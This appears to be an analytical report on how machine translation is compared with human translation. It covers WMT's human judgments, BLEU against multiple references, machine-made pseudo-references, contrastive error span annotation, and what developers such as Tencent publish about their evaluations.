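Professional error marking no longer reliably puts human translations first. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) gives the rank of the human reference in WMT's MQM evaluations from 2022 to 2024. The reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. For Japanese to Chinese it was second of 15, and for English to Spanish eighth of 15. The two English-to-German references were sixth and ninth of 19.

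These rankings compare one human translator with the best of more than a dozen systems, which gives the machines an advantage when scores are close. The references also varied in quality, with raters marking at least one error in 19% of the segments in one set and 87% in another. Still, raters using the same general method in 2020 ranked all five human translations above every machine that Freitag and colleagues tested, so careless raters are unlikely to explain the change.

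Popov and colleagues examined what "better" meant for English to Russian, one of the language pairs in WMT's 2024 evaluation. They had 13 professional translators judge the released translations of 497 segments, including the human reference and the output of the seven best systems. The translators marked errors, rated their severity on a five-point scale, and scored accuracy and fluency separately.

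| Set of translations | Accuracy (0–100) | Fluency (0–100) | Total error severity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 | 11.25 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 | 12.56 |
| Human reference | 80.81 | 87.08 | 12.15 |
| GPT-4 | 78.12 | 74.81 | 15.87 |
| Yandex | 73.87 | 82.82 | 13.97 |

Two systems beat the human translation on accuracy, and none beat it on fluency. The top three tied on total error severity. A developer can therefore announce a machine win, a human win or parity from the same judgments, depending on how it combines accuracy and fluency. Microsoft had asked its raters only about meaning. If machines have improved most in accuracy, repeating that question today would give them the most favourable comparison.

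The study also had in-house evaluators repeat WMT's procedure, to separate the effect of the raters from that of the method. In this procedure, called Error Span Annotation, raters mark errors as major or minor and then give a score from 0 to 100. The in-house evaluators spent a median of 2.46 minutes on each translation, more than four times as long as WMT's raters. On the 497 segments, WMT's original scores separated the eight sets of translations into two clusters, one of which contained seven sets. The in-house evaluators' scores separated them into six clusters. WMT's raters had found 21% of the errors that the professional translators marked, while the professionals found 90% of those that WMT's raters had marked.

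Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose system was in the comparison, although it came sixth of eight on accuracy. The scores describe an older generation of models, from 2024. The study shows how close those models already were to one professional translation, and it gives no reason to think current models still trail that translation in fluency.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the kind of human translation matters too. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports results from FACET, a language model that judges translations without a reference. Across language pairs, FACET gave human post-editing a mean rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, and human translation from scratch a mean rank of 13.3. Post-editing may really be better when people start from strong machine output. FACET may also favor literal translations, as Freitag and colleagues found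 less expert raters did. According to the paper, only human judgments can separate these explanations.

For some languages, nobody can make the comparison. WMT's 2026 task included ten language pairs with no human translations, so Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) built substitute references from machine output for *In the Blind*. These references can help rank systems, but they can't show whether any system has reached human quality.

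Models that translate ordinary text well can also still make errors that a person would avoid. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) released the Last Translation Benchmark in September, with 3,456 difficult examples in 109 languages. For each example, contributors wrote or found a passage, supplied a correct translation and stated what any translation had to get right. They could submit an example only if at least eight of ten models failed it. In one example, two nurses share the men's 100-metre world record, and the models translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses.

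The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 43.8% of the text examples chosen for evaluation, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 34.4%. The human translations passed 99.1%, largely because contributors could only submit examples whose human translation passed. Zouhar and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, so these percentages can't be compared with Microsoft's scores or used to estimate how often a model fails on everyday text. They do show that models which perform well on standard tests still make serious errors that a competent translator can avoid. When the researchers showed models the pass criteria, the average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%, so the models could usually produce a correct translation when told what to look out for.

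Human raters had a similar problem. Zouhar and colleagues asked 22 people fluent in the relevant languages to score translations of 317 examples, first without the criteria and then with them. Without the criteria, the human translations averaged 81.4 and those by Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 77.0. With them, the averages were 90.8 and 68.1. The criteria may have steered the raters towards the contributor's opinion, especially as the contributor had also written the human translation. But the raters had probably often overlooked the error the first time, even though they knew both languages and were comparing several translations side by side.

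## What additional reference translations make it possible to check

Outsiders need at least one more human translation of a text to see how another translator would have handled it. New raters can judge the released human translation more carefully, but their ratings can't show this.

A reference translation can be the standard for judging a system's output or the human translation that the output is compared with in a parity test. The same translation can't be both in one test, because it would match itself perfectly, so WMT needed two human translations for German to English in 2019.

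### One system's output against three yardsticks

BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference. The standard version counts shared sequences of one to four words and penalises translations that are too short.

Suppose a system writes "the factory stopped production last year" and the reference reads "the factory halted production late last year". Five of the system's six words occur in the reference, but only two of its five word pairs do: "the factory" and "last year". The system loses credit for "stopped", although the word is correct. A second reference containing "stopped production" would restore the credit, because a word or sequence of words counts if it occurs in any reference. Scores therefore rise as references are added, and they are comparable only when they are based on the same references.

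Hassan and colleagues calculated BLEU for six systems against the original WMT reference, the post-edited Reference-PE and the from-scratch Reference-HT, separately and in combination. The table adds the raters' mean scores from the pooled campaigns:

| System | Raters' mean score | BLEU: WMT | BLEU: PE | BLEU: HT | BLEU: WMT and HT | BLEU: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combo-6 | 69.0 | 28.07 | 29.90 | 20.70 | 37.77 | 45.64 |
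| Combo-5 | 68.9 | 28.18 | 29.61 | 20.48 | 37.54 | 45.32 |
| Combo-4 | 68.6 | 28.30 | 29.79 | 20.47 | 37.73 | 45.62 |
| Sogou | 62.3 | 26.37 | 30.69 | 19.71 | 35.47 | 44.18 |
| Microsoft Translator | 56.0 | 24.38 | 28.82 | 17.12 | 32.17 | 41.21 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 | 33.56 | 46.97 | 17.70 | 40.55 | 59.37 |

Raters ranked Google Translate last, but its BLEU score against Reference-PE is 16 points higher than the next system's. The translators who made Reference-PE by correcting Google's output evidently kept much of its wording, so Google's score mostly measures how little they changed. Against Reference-HT, Google falls to fifth, and the other five systems are in the same order as in the raters' ranking.

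A reader could not have spotted the problem from the size of Google's lead on Reference-PE. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 3-point BLEU difference in WMT's 2025 data gave 80% confidence that human raters would find a significant difference in the same direction. Those data cover other languages and use references that translators wrote from scratch, but somebody who applied the same rule to Reference-PE would have been very confident that Google's system was the best of the six.

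Google also leads by 5 points against the original WMT reference, which nobody has described as post-edited. Hassan and colleagues don't explain this lead, but they report that crowd workers often use online machine translation when asked to write references. WMT's translators may have consulted Google Translate. The lead could also come from contamination, since the test set was already public when Microsoft collected Google's output. Outsiders could test these explanations by splitting the segments by original language. In the reverse half, the WMT reference is the original English article, so nobody made it by correcting Google's output. If post-editing explains the lead, most of it should come from the forward half.

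If Microsoft had commissioned only Reference-PE, Google's system would have scored highest against both available references. Another system scores higher only against the from-scratch translation. Scoring against all three references together doesn't solve the problem, because a match with any one of them earns credit, and Google still leads by almost 14 points. Averaging the three separate scores also leaves Google in first place. A developer should therefore report the score against each reference separately and explain how the translators made each one.

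Even a reference translated from scratch is a poor standard for judging other human translations. In the 2019 German-to-English test, the machine's output had a higher BLEU score against the reference than the second human translation did. When Toral scored the machine against that second translation instead, it reached 26.5, still above the 21.9 that the two human translations scored against each other. If BLEU decided parity, the machine would have beaten a professional translator with either translation as the reference.

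### A second professional translation

The human translations that machine output is compared with differ in quality as well as wording. Läubli and colleagues ordered a new English translation from a different vendor, covering only the articles in Microsoft's test set that were originally written in Chinese. The order included a check by a native English speaker. Professional translators then compared this version, Human B, with both Reference-HT and Combo-6, using the same method as in the earlier comparison of those two.

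The table gives the results for whole documents, with 200 judgments for each question:

| Comparison | Adequacy: first better / tie / second better | Fluency: first better / tie / second better |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-HT and Combo-6 | 52% / 11% / 37% | 49.5% / 28.5% / 22% |
| Human B and Combo-6 | 50% / 9% / 41% | 61% / 21% / 18% |
| Reference-HT and Human B | 64% / 9% / 27% | 34% / 22% / 44% |

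Raters found a larger difference in adequacy between the two professional translations, Reference-HT and Human B, than between Reference-HT and the machine translation, Combo-6. Excluding ties, they preferred Reference-HT to Human B in 70% of judgments and to Combo-6 in 58%. Human B's lead over Combo-6 was not significant. A developer who tested adequacy on whole documents could therefore have reported that humans outperformed the machine or that the two were on par, depending on which vendor's translation they used.

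The human lead in fluency doesn't depend on which vendor did the translation. Raters clearly preferred both human translations to Combo-6, and the difference between the two human versions was not significant. The additional translation strengthens the evidence for a human lead in fluency but weakens the evidence for one in adequacy.

The evidence for parity between Human B and Combo-6 is weaker when raters saw isolated sentences. Läubli and colleagues also report no significant difference in adequacy in that setting, but their percentages correspond to 194 judgments favoring Human B and 144 favoring Combo-6. The sign test they used gives p ≈ 0.008 for that split. The true p-value is probably higher because two people judged each sentence, so the judgments are not fully independent, but the result still hardly supports calling the two equal.

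Two pairwise comparisons also don't reliably predict a third. Human B was slightly ahead of Combo-6, even though Reference-HT beat Human B by more than it beat Combo-6. This could be due to chance, differences between raters, or the side-by-side format, which makes an omission easier to notice when the other translation includes the missing words. Outsiders should therefore compare the machine directly with each human translation instead of inferring one result from the other two.

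### Counting the errors in all three

To find out why the translations differed, one of Läubli's co-authors, a native speaker of Chinese and English, marked errors in 150 sentences from each version. The sentences appeared in the context of their documents, in an order that hid which version was which. The table counts the sentences with at least one error of each type:

| Error type | Reference-HT | Human B | Combo-6 |
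|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |
| Incorrect word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Missing word that affects meaning | 22 | 62 | 34 |
| Name of a person, place or organisation | 16 | 19 | 30 |
| Word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Error visible only in context | 6 | 9 | 12 |

Human B's weakness was missing content. For example, where a Chinese sentence reported that executives of the retailer Suning had recently been meeting Apple, Human B left out "recently", which both Reference-HT and Combo-6 included. Läubli and colleagues concluded that the native English check had made the text more fluent but less accurate. In most other categories, Human B was close to Reference-HT and better than the machine.

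The share of sentences with any kind of error does not show this. Human B had errors in 69% of sentences and Combo-6 in 79%, which is not a significant difference. But a reader might prefer a translation that omits details to one that uses wrong words, or the reverse, depending on what the translation is for.

The counts can also be compared with Microsoft's own error analysis. Hassan and colleagues found incorrect words in about 8% of Combo-6's sentences, while Läubli's co-author, using nearly the same categories, found them in 57%. The annotators must have applied very different standards, because the easier reverse segments in Microsoft's sample can't plausibly account for a sevenfold difference. Microsoft checked only the machine's output, so readers had no human error rate to compare it with. An annotator's strictness distorts the comparison less when the same person marks every version,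 although that person's habits may still favour one style of translation.

### What "human level" means when translators differ

On the forward segments in Microsoft's data, Combo-6 averaged 64.3, almost exactly halfway between Reference-HT (67.1) and the original WMT reference (61.1).

A claim that a machine translates as well as "professional translators" is a claim about a population of people, but most tests sample only one translation from it. Testing more sentences doesn't fix this. Suppose that translators' average scores vary with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and that the gap between machine and human varies from segment to segment with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If $k$ translators each translate the same $n$ segments, the standard error of the gap between the machine and the average translator is roughly:

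$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

If $\tau$ is 4 points and $\sigma$ is 25 points, the standard error with one translator and 200 segments is 4.4 points. Testing 2,000 segments reduces it only to 4.0. Having four translators each translate the original 200 segments reduces it to 2.7, and requires 800 translations instead of 2,000. The averages of the two human translations above are consistent with a $\tau$ of about 4, though two translations are far too few for a reliable estimate.

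WMT's recent results have the same limitation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human translation was in the top cluster for only 6 of 15 language pairs. It was alone at the top for English to Icelandic, 20 points ahead of the best system, but in the fourth cluster for English to Serbian. Different sponsors paid for different language pairs, so several agencies supplied the translations. With only one human translation per pair, readers can't tell how much of the contrast comes from how well the systems translate each language pair and how much from the quality of the agencies' translations.

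A developer with one human translation can still make a narrower claim, such as "raters found no difference between our system and one agency's translation of these articles". With several translations, it can report how many the system matched. Beating the weakest of four professionals is an achievement, but customers who hire the strongest will want to know if the system beat only the weakest.

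### Commissioning a reference

The source text should be originally written in the source language, because translated source text inflated the machines' scores in Microsoft's test. Translators should work from scratch, under instructions not to use machine translation. A second reference should come from a different vendor, since one vendor's recruitment and editing practices affect everything it delivers.

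BLEU can show whether translators corrected machine output instead of translating from scratch, as long as the developer saves the output of the main online translation services on the day the work starts, so that the references can be compared with it. A much higher score for one service than for the others is more informative than a high score alone, because formulaic sentences produce matches anyway. Corrected chatbot output is harder to detect, since a chatbot may word the same translation differently each time.

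Läubli and colleagues advise against heavy editing for fluency. A reviser should compare the translation with the source text, not just polish the English. The developer can also keep the first drafts. Läubli and colleagues had to infer from the finished text that editing had removed content from Human B. They could have confirmed this with a first draft.

Somebody who knows both languages should then check the result. WMT used two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, to assess its 2025 references. The models gave their lowest average scores to the Russian and Icelandic translations. Human raters also ranked the Russian one fairly low, but ranked the Icelandic one first. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that Command A, which was not optimised for Icelandic, systematically underrated that translation. A developer who relied on the models' scores could have replaced one of its best references.

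The release should include a record of how each translation came about, for example:

> Reference B is an English translation of 123 news articles first written in Chinese. Two translators from [vendor name], both native English speakers with at least five years' experience in news, translated whole articles from scratch between 4 and 22 May. They were told not to use machine translation or chatbots. A reviser compared the English with the Chinese and corrected only errors. The first drafts are in a separate file.

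This record should also mention any help the translators had that the systems lacked. For the Czech speech texts in WMT's 2025 test, translators used the videos to correct the automatic transcripts before translating. The systems received the videos and the uncorrected transcripts. If the human translations scored higher on those texts, the corrected transcripts could be part of the reason.

WMT (2026) defined a field in its 2026 evaluation data that labels each reference as human, post-edited or machine-generated. This is a good start, but a post-edited reference also needs the name of the system that produced the first version, because that system's scores are the most likely to be inflated.

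Post-editing is less of a problem when the translation is only a competitor. Many professionals now work this way, so a post-edited version can represent what a customer would buy. According to Kanojia and colleagues, translation from scratch had the highest average of all 44 entries in WMT's 2026 human evaluation. Post-editing came eighth when they averaged over segments and second when they averaged over documents. The raters therefore didn't strongly favor post-editing, although the automatic judge FACET had on the same task.

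However, the two human averages may cover different texts. Kanojia and colleagues also compared each kind of human translation with their own machine-made references on identical segments. Translations from scratch scored 5.7 points higher than the machine-made references, and post-edited translations scored 5.8 points higher, so the evidence doesn't establish that either method produces better translations than the other.

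### Replacing human references with machine output

In 2025, professional translators wrote references from scratch for 14 of the 16 language pairs in WMT's task for automatic evaluation. WMT (2026) announced that the 2026 references would instead be made by correcting machine output or by generating and selecting machine translations. Human references are slow and expensive to produce, especially for many languages at once.

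Kanojia and colleagues built their substitutes, called pseudo-references, for the ten language pairs without human translations and for six others. They had seven models translate 3,277 documents with various prompts, which produced about 80,000 candidates. They scored the candidates with three metrics that need no reference, and a program selected one per document. GPT-5.5 could then correct weak choices, but the final set used its corrections for only 29 documents.

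The first version of this process selected 154 documents that a language-identification program flagged as in the wrong language. Nine of these were false alarms where the program mistook Indonesian for Malay. Most of the others were fluent translations into a larger neighbouring language. Of 198 selections for Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, and the metrics had scored these above correct Kazakh translations. Kanojia and colleagues added a penalty for the wrong language, which removed all the flagged documents.

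Human raters later scored the finished references. Where the program had kept a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the references scored within about 2 points of the six strongest systems in the evaluation. Where it had kept a translation by a smaller open model, they scored 14 to 17 points below those systems, and about 24 points below on spoken texts. Gemini's own entry scored almost the same on both groups of segments, so the texts were not harder, and the gap arose because the metrics had led the program to keep worse translations.

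Despite these weaknesses, the pseudo-references worked about as well as human references for ranking systems. Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems with chrF, a metric that counts shared character sequences, on 1,363 segments that also had a human translation written from scratch. They compared each ranking with the raters' ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.83 with the pseudo-references and 0.82 with the human translations.

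A ranking that is good overall can still misplace one system. GPT-5.5, which supplied 23% of the pseudo-references, had the highest chrF score, but human raters ranked it eighth. Google had a similar but larger advantage against Reference-PE in 2018. Because Kanojia and colleagues released the origin of every reference, outsiders can exclude those from GPT-5.5 and recalculate the ranking.

Another argument against human references is that language models can now judge translations without them. In WMT's 2025 data, GPT-4.1 without a reference agreed with human raters about which systems were better as closely (0.849, where 1 is perfect agreement) as the best judge that used one (0.846). References helped more with individual segments. TASER, a judge built on OpenAI's o3, scored 0.549 on segments with a reference and 0.499 without, and the three best segment-level methods all used references.

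Poor references can do more harm than good. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs whose human references raters had ranked first with pairs whose references they had ranked much lower. For BLEU and four other simple metrics, agreement with raters was about 0.15 lower in the second group. Several language models that judged without references did better in the second group, perhaps because it consisted of German, Russian and Chinese, which they handle well. Because the two groups differ in language, the exact effect of a poor reference is uncertain.

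For ranking systems in well-resourced languages, a second human reference may now add little to a good automatic judge. The evidence for this is much weaker in smaller languages. Kanojia and colleagues could compare pseudo-references with human ones only for language pairs that had both. Kazakh, Belarusian and Armenian, where most of the wrong-language selections occurred, had no human translations, so nobody can make the comparison there. It wouldn't take many translations to change this, since the existing result is based on 1,363 segments from at most six language pairs.

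## What evaluation campaigns and AI developers publish now

Kanojia and colleagues could compare their machine-made references with human ones because WMT publishes its raters' judgments. After the 2025 campaign, WMT put all submissions, source texts, references and human judgments in a public GitHub repository. Users of the 2026 release have described in detail what it contains and what it lacks, so that release is a good basis for judging what developers publish about their own systems.

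### The WMT release of 2026

In its plans for the year, WMT listed 23 translation directions and said people would evaluate every system except obviously broken ones, instead of letting automatic scores eliminate the weakest. Kanojia and colleagues, who had entered their references as a competing system, counted 23 campaigns, 48 systems, 561,481 marked errors and 102,060 annotation items, excluding tutorials and attention checks. They also counted 383 raters, although this figure may cover only the 16 language pairs they studied. The busiest rater supplied 3.8% of the annotations, compared with about 7% for each worker in a Microsoft campaign in 2018.

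An annotation item probably covers more than one judged translation. The totals average 5.5 errors per item, but the three entries for which Kanojia and colleagues give error rates averaged only 0.8 to 1.6 per segment. WMT's raters saw several translations of a text together, so each item may be one segment with all the translations on the screen. If so, using 102,060 as *N*, the number of judgments, would underestimate it several times over.

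### How error span annotation works

WMT's raters used Error Span Annotation (ESA), marking minor and major errors before giving each translation a score from 0 to 100. If the source text says a clinic closes at noon and the translation says it opens at noon, the rater would highlight "opens", label it major and perhaps give a score of 40. An accurate but slightly clumsy translation might get one minor error and a score of 90.

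Unlike MQM, the method in Google's 2021 study, ESA has no error categories, which saves time. Outsiders can still see where each rater marked a problem and judge the passage for themselves.

In 2026, WMT used a contrastive version of ESA, in which raters judge several translations of the same document side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on English-to-Japanese translations from WMT's 2025 campaign. Professional translators judged 97 segments from 38 documents, each translated by nine machine systems and one person. They saw between one and four translations at a time. Scores went up in steps of 5, with a description for each range. A score of 85 or more meant the translation needed little or no proofreading, and a score of 20 or less meant the text needed retranslating.

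| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Average difference between two raters | Average difference when one rater repeats a judgment | Human translation | Best machine system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 75.5 (5th of 10) | 80.4 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 81.2 (joint 4th) | 86.2 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 81.3 (3rd) | 83.2 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 81.1 (3rd) | 82.5 |

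Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing raters three translations at once, which reduced the time per segment by 31% and brought raters' scores closest together. They also looked for biases, such as a translation's position on the screen affecting its score, and concluded that these had a negligible practical effect on quality evaluation.

That may be true for choosing the best of ten systems, but a parity claim can depend on a smaller difference. The machine led the human translation by about 5 points when raters saw one or two translations at a time, and by less than 2 points when they saw three or four. With 97 segments, chance could explain some of this change. The researchers did find that a translation's score changed very slightly but consistently when a stronger system's translation was on the same screen. A release of contrastive judgments therefore needs a code for each screen,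 so that outsiders can see which translations the rater compared. It should also indicate whether the recorded times include revisions, because raters could return to earlier screens and change their scores.

Knowing what a translation appeared next to is even more important when raters only pick a winner, as they do on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. Suppose chatbot A wins 60% of its votes against a strong opponent and chatbot B wins 60% against a weak one. If the strong opponent beats the weak one 70% of the time, A is probably much better than B despite having the same win rate. Ranking chatbots that faced different opponents requires a statistical model, and outsiders can't check the model's ranking without knowing which two chatbots were compared in every vote.

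### Working with the WMT files

The WMT judgments and the test documents use different identifiers, so WMT supplies a table that links them. Kanojia and colleagues matched records by domain, document number, source language and target language, and found exactly one match for each of their 3,277 documents. The release also contains the judged translations in segments, which the team joined to confirm which of its 14 candidate files the raters had seen. One file matched character for character in all 2,292 judged documents.

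The judgments' field for error category is empty in all 561,481 cases because ESA doesn't ask raters for categories. Outsiders therefore can't separate errors of meaning from awkward wording, a distinction that can decide whether a parity claim holds, as in the English-to-Russian study by Popov and colleagues.

Outsiders can use the severity labels to test how much the result depends on the weight given to major errors. Translations from scratch averaged 1.22 errors per segment, including 0.30 major ones. Post-edited translations had fewer errors overall, 0.81, but slightly more major ones, 0.36. If a major error counts as 5 points and a minor one as 1, post-editing has the lower penalty per segment, 2.25 points against 2.42. If a major error counts as 10 points, translation from scratch has the lower penalty, 3.92 against 4.05. The two averages may cover different texts, so this calculation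 can't show which method is better.

Counting highlighted characters would be a worse measure. Kanojia and colleagues found that 12.7% of the marks have no length because they show where something should be inserted. These marks made up 7.9% of the errors in translations written from scratch and 19.7% in post-edited ones, so counting characters would leave out a larger share of the post-editors' errors.

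WMT's release doesn't state how to combine the scores into an official result. This makes a large difference to Kanojia and colleagues' entry, whose scores varied by type of text:

| Type of text | Documents | Segments | Mean score, by segment | Mean score, by document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 72 | 1,825 | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| News | 179 | 2,130 | 82.6 | 82.2 |
| Fact-checking | 6 | 32 | 85.2 | 85.5 |
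| Social media | 509 | 2,130 | 68.5 | 71.9 |
| Education | 10 | 33 | 81.8 | 77.9 |
| Speech | 1,516 | 1,516 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| All | 2,292 | 7,666 | 75.8 | 67.4 |

Raters saw each speech document as a single segment, whereas software documents averaged 25 segments, so speech accounts for 20% of the segments but 66% of the documents. The entry ranks 13th of 44 when scores are averaged over segments, and 20th when they are averaged within documents first. Both methods are valid, but the first gives long documents more weight, while the second counts a short video transcript as much as a long software file. A developer who chose between them after seeing the scores could gain seven places, so the choice should be part of the plan the developer writes before collecting any judgments.

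Raters also judged different samples of text for different systems. They covered all 198 documents in Kanojia and colleagues' entry for five language pairs, but only 25 for English to Simplified Chinese. The team therefore treats the overall ranking as merely descriptive and compares two systems only on segments that raters scored for both.

Rater codes let the team check whether harsh raters explain the pseudo-references' lower scores, and they don't. The pseudo-references scored 5.3 points below human translations made from scratch when different people rated the two, and 6.4 points below when the same person rated both. For post-edited translations, the corresponding gaps were 6.2 and 5.1 points.

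About a fifth of the translated segments had more than one set of annotations. Kanojia and colleagues first averaged the sets for each segment so that no segment would count twice.

WMT issued the data three times, on 12 August, 19 August and 2 September. Each release kept the raters, items and systems from the one before, but Kanojia and colleagues did not check whether any existing scores had changed. Anyone who recomputes the results should state which release they used, or a later reader may mistake a correction in the data for an error in the analysis.

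### What outsiders learned from the judgments

The WMT judgments also provide evidence about models whose developers had no control over the test. Kanojia and colleagues' program selected many of its references from TranslateGemma, Google's open translation model, and HY-MT1.5, an earlier model from the Chinese company Tencent. It made its choices mainly with MetricX, an automatic metric that predicts the severity of errors on a scale from 0 to 25. The human scores later showed how well those choices had worked:

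| Source of the selected translation | Documents | Human score (higher is better) | MetricX, all candidates (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 506 | 80.9 | 5.11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 578 | 79.0 | 5.06 |
| Aya Expanse | 89 | 67.1 | 12.53 |
| Tower-Plus | 122 | 63.9 | 9.51 |
| EuroLLM | 35 | 62.6 | 13.03 |
| TranslateGemma | 564 | 54.1 | 4.63 |
| HY-MT1.5 | 377 | 52.8 | 5.40 |

TranslateGemma had the best MetricX score of the seven sources, but its selected translations ranked second to last in the human ratings. The rank correlation between MetricX and human scores across the seven sources was 0.07.

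These figures don't measure how well TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5 translate in general. The program selected translations with good MetricX scores, so it tended to pick ones that MetricX had overrated. The models' other translations may have been better. Each model's average also covers a different set of documents, many of them speech transcripts. To estimate the models' normal quality, people would have to judge their complete output on the same test. Still, the comparison is a reason not to accept a developer's automatic scores in place of human ones.

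Older releases remain useful too. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) describes an experiment in which raters review existing error marks instead of starting with an unmarked text. They can move or delete a mark, change its category or severity, or add new ones. The experiment used English-to-German and Chinese-to-English news translations from WMT's 2023 campaign. Each segment already had three sets of human annotations and two automatic ones, so the researchers could study how people revise earlier judgments without first paying for new annotations.

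Outsiders can also use released error positions to test error-detection software. Kanojia and colleagues tested xCOMET, a metric that highlights errors in translations, on the best-rated translations from WMT's 2025 campaign. Human raters marked an average of 0.72 errors per paragraph, while xCOMET marked 6.77. In the 542 texts where people had found at least one error, xCOMET located 46% of the human marks, but only 20% of its own marks overlapped with one. Some of the others may have been real errors that the raters missed, but xCOMET's error counts can't replace theirs.

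### Tencent's claims for Hy-MT3

Developers' reports often mix automatic and human results, and readers have to check which is which. *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Tencent's latest family of translation models. According to the abstract, the share of real-world samples with mistranslations fell by 43% compared with the previous generation. The main text shows that language models counted these errors, finding mistranslations in 56.0% of 5,000 samples from the old model and 31.8% from the new one.

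The counts come from TransRubric, a method Tencent developed and released that has language models list the errors in a translation and score it. Zheng and colleagues tested it against WMT's 2026 human scores for eight language pairs. Its average agreement with the raters was 0.832, compared with 0.830 for the best official entry. Outsiders can repeat this test because WMT's scores are public.

However, the test doesn't validate the 43% figure. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash was the judge in the test, whereas DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B judged the Hy-MT3 results. The test also covered only TransRubric's scores, not its ability to recognise a mistranslation. WMT's 2026 data can't be used to check that ability, because the field for error categories is empty. Tencent could make the check possible by having people classify the errors in a few hundred of the 5,000 samples and publishing their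 annotations beside TransRubric's.

Another possible conflict of interest is that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both one of TransRubric's two judges and, in its slower "thinking" mode, one of the systems under test. It had the highest average of any system on general translation, 94.09. A second automatic method, which used an OpenAI model as the judge, ranked it fourth among the thinking models. DeepSeek's model may have scored its own translations too high, or the two methods may measure different qualities. Hy-MT3's largest model led the non-thinking systems under both methods, so its lead doesn't depend on DeepSeek's judging.

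Zheng and colleagues did compare TransRubric with human raters. Ten professional annotators each scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, and TransRubric scored each translation ten times. The standard deviation of the ten scores for a translation averaged 15.57 points for the annotators and 3.31 for TransRubric. Zheng and colleagues conclude that TransRubric is "far more consistent than human judgments".

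This compares ten different people with one automatic method run ten times. A fairer comparison would have each person score the same translations twice. In Zouhar and colleagues' Japanese experiment, two raters' scores differed by 17 to 20 points on average, but one rater's repeated scores differed by only 8 to 14. Some of the spread among Tencent's annotators probably reflects strict and generous scoring, which standardising the scores would remove. Outsiders could calculate how much if they had the 6,510 individual scores and a code identifying each annotator. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate, for example by giving every translation a score of 80.

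Zheng and colleagues also measured accuracy by checking how often each rater preferred the same translation as a panel of experts. TransRubric agreed with the experts on 390 of 651 pairs (59.91%) and came fourth of 11. The three annotators ahead of it agreed on 391, 393 and 399 pairs, so the top four are practically level. The experts had started from the annotators' own scores and revised them, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge may have favoured the annotators.

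### Recovering counts from percentages

Hy-MT3's other human evaluation covers video games. Tencent's researchers worked with the team behind the company's game *Honor of Kings* to test six models. They report four error rates and an overall human rating for each model, but not how many raters or samples they used or how much the ratings varied.

Outsiders can recover part of this from the percentages, because each must correspond to a whole number of samples. The smallest sample size that fits all 20 error rates for the other five models is 2,601. This gives the following counts:

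| Model | Wrong language | Broken placeholder | Broken formatting | Wrong term | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | about 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 89.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 4 | 12 | 7 | 88.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17 | 3 | 12 | 14 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73 | 11 | 36 | 30 | 83.4 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 55 | 9 | 36 | 21 | 83.2 |

A placeholder is a piece of code that the game replaces with text such as a player's name. The count for Hy-MT3 in the first column is approximate because the published rate, 0.24%, doesn't match any whole number of errors out of 2,601 (six would be 0.23%). Tencent may have scored its own model on a slightly different number of samples, or the published rate may be slightly wrong.

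The counts support some of Tencent's conclusions better than others. If the errors are independent and the samples are the same size, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between Hy-MT3's 2 wrong terms and Gemini's 14 (p ≈ 0.004). The difference between Hy-MT3 and GPT-5.5, which had 7 wrong terms, could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.18), and so could the difference between Hy-MT3 and Gemini in wrong-language output (p ≈ 0.45). Even the first result would be weaker if a single difficult term appeared in many samples, which outsiders could check only with the individual records.

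Outsiders can't check the overall rating in a similar way. Hy-MT3 leads Gemini by 0.9 points, but without the individual ratings or at least their spread, outsiders can't tell whether the lead is meaningful. They also can't have new people judge the translations unless Tencent publishes them.

### How the releases compare

Several research teams have published more than Tencent's report contains. Popov and colleagues put their 3,976 annotated translations on Hugging Face, and Zouhar and colleagues link to the code and data for their experiment with contrastive ESA. The Last Translation Benchmark, by a different team also led by Zouhar, has a licence that allows anyone to reuse the examples if they give credit. The table compares these releases with what Tencent's report prints:

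| Evaluation | Who judged | Published material | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2026 | Up to several hundred raters | Translations, individual scores, error positions and severities, rater codes; human translations for some language pairs | Recalculate rankings, test other ways of averaging, compare raters, have the translations judged again |
| Popov and colleagues, English to Russian | 13 professional translators | 3,976 annotated translations, including a human one for each segment | Test how the ranking depends on accuracy, fluency and severity |
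| Zouhar and colleagues, contrastive ESA | Professional translators | Code and data | Examine how the number of translations on screen affects scores |
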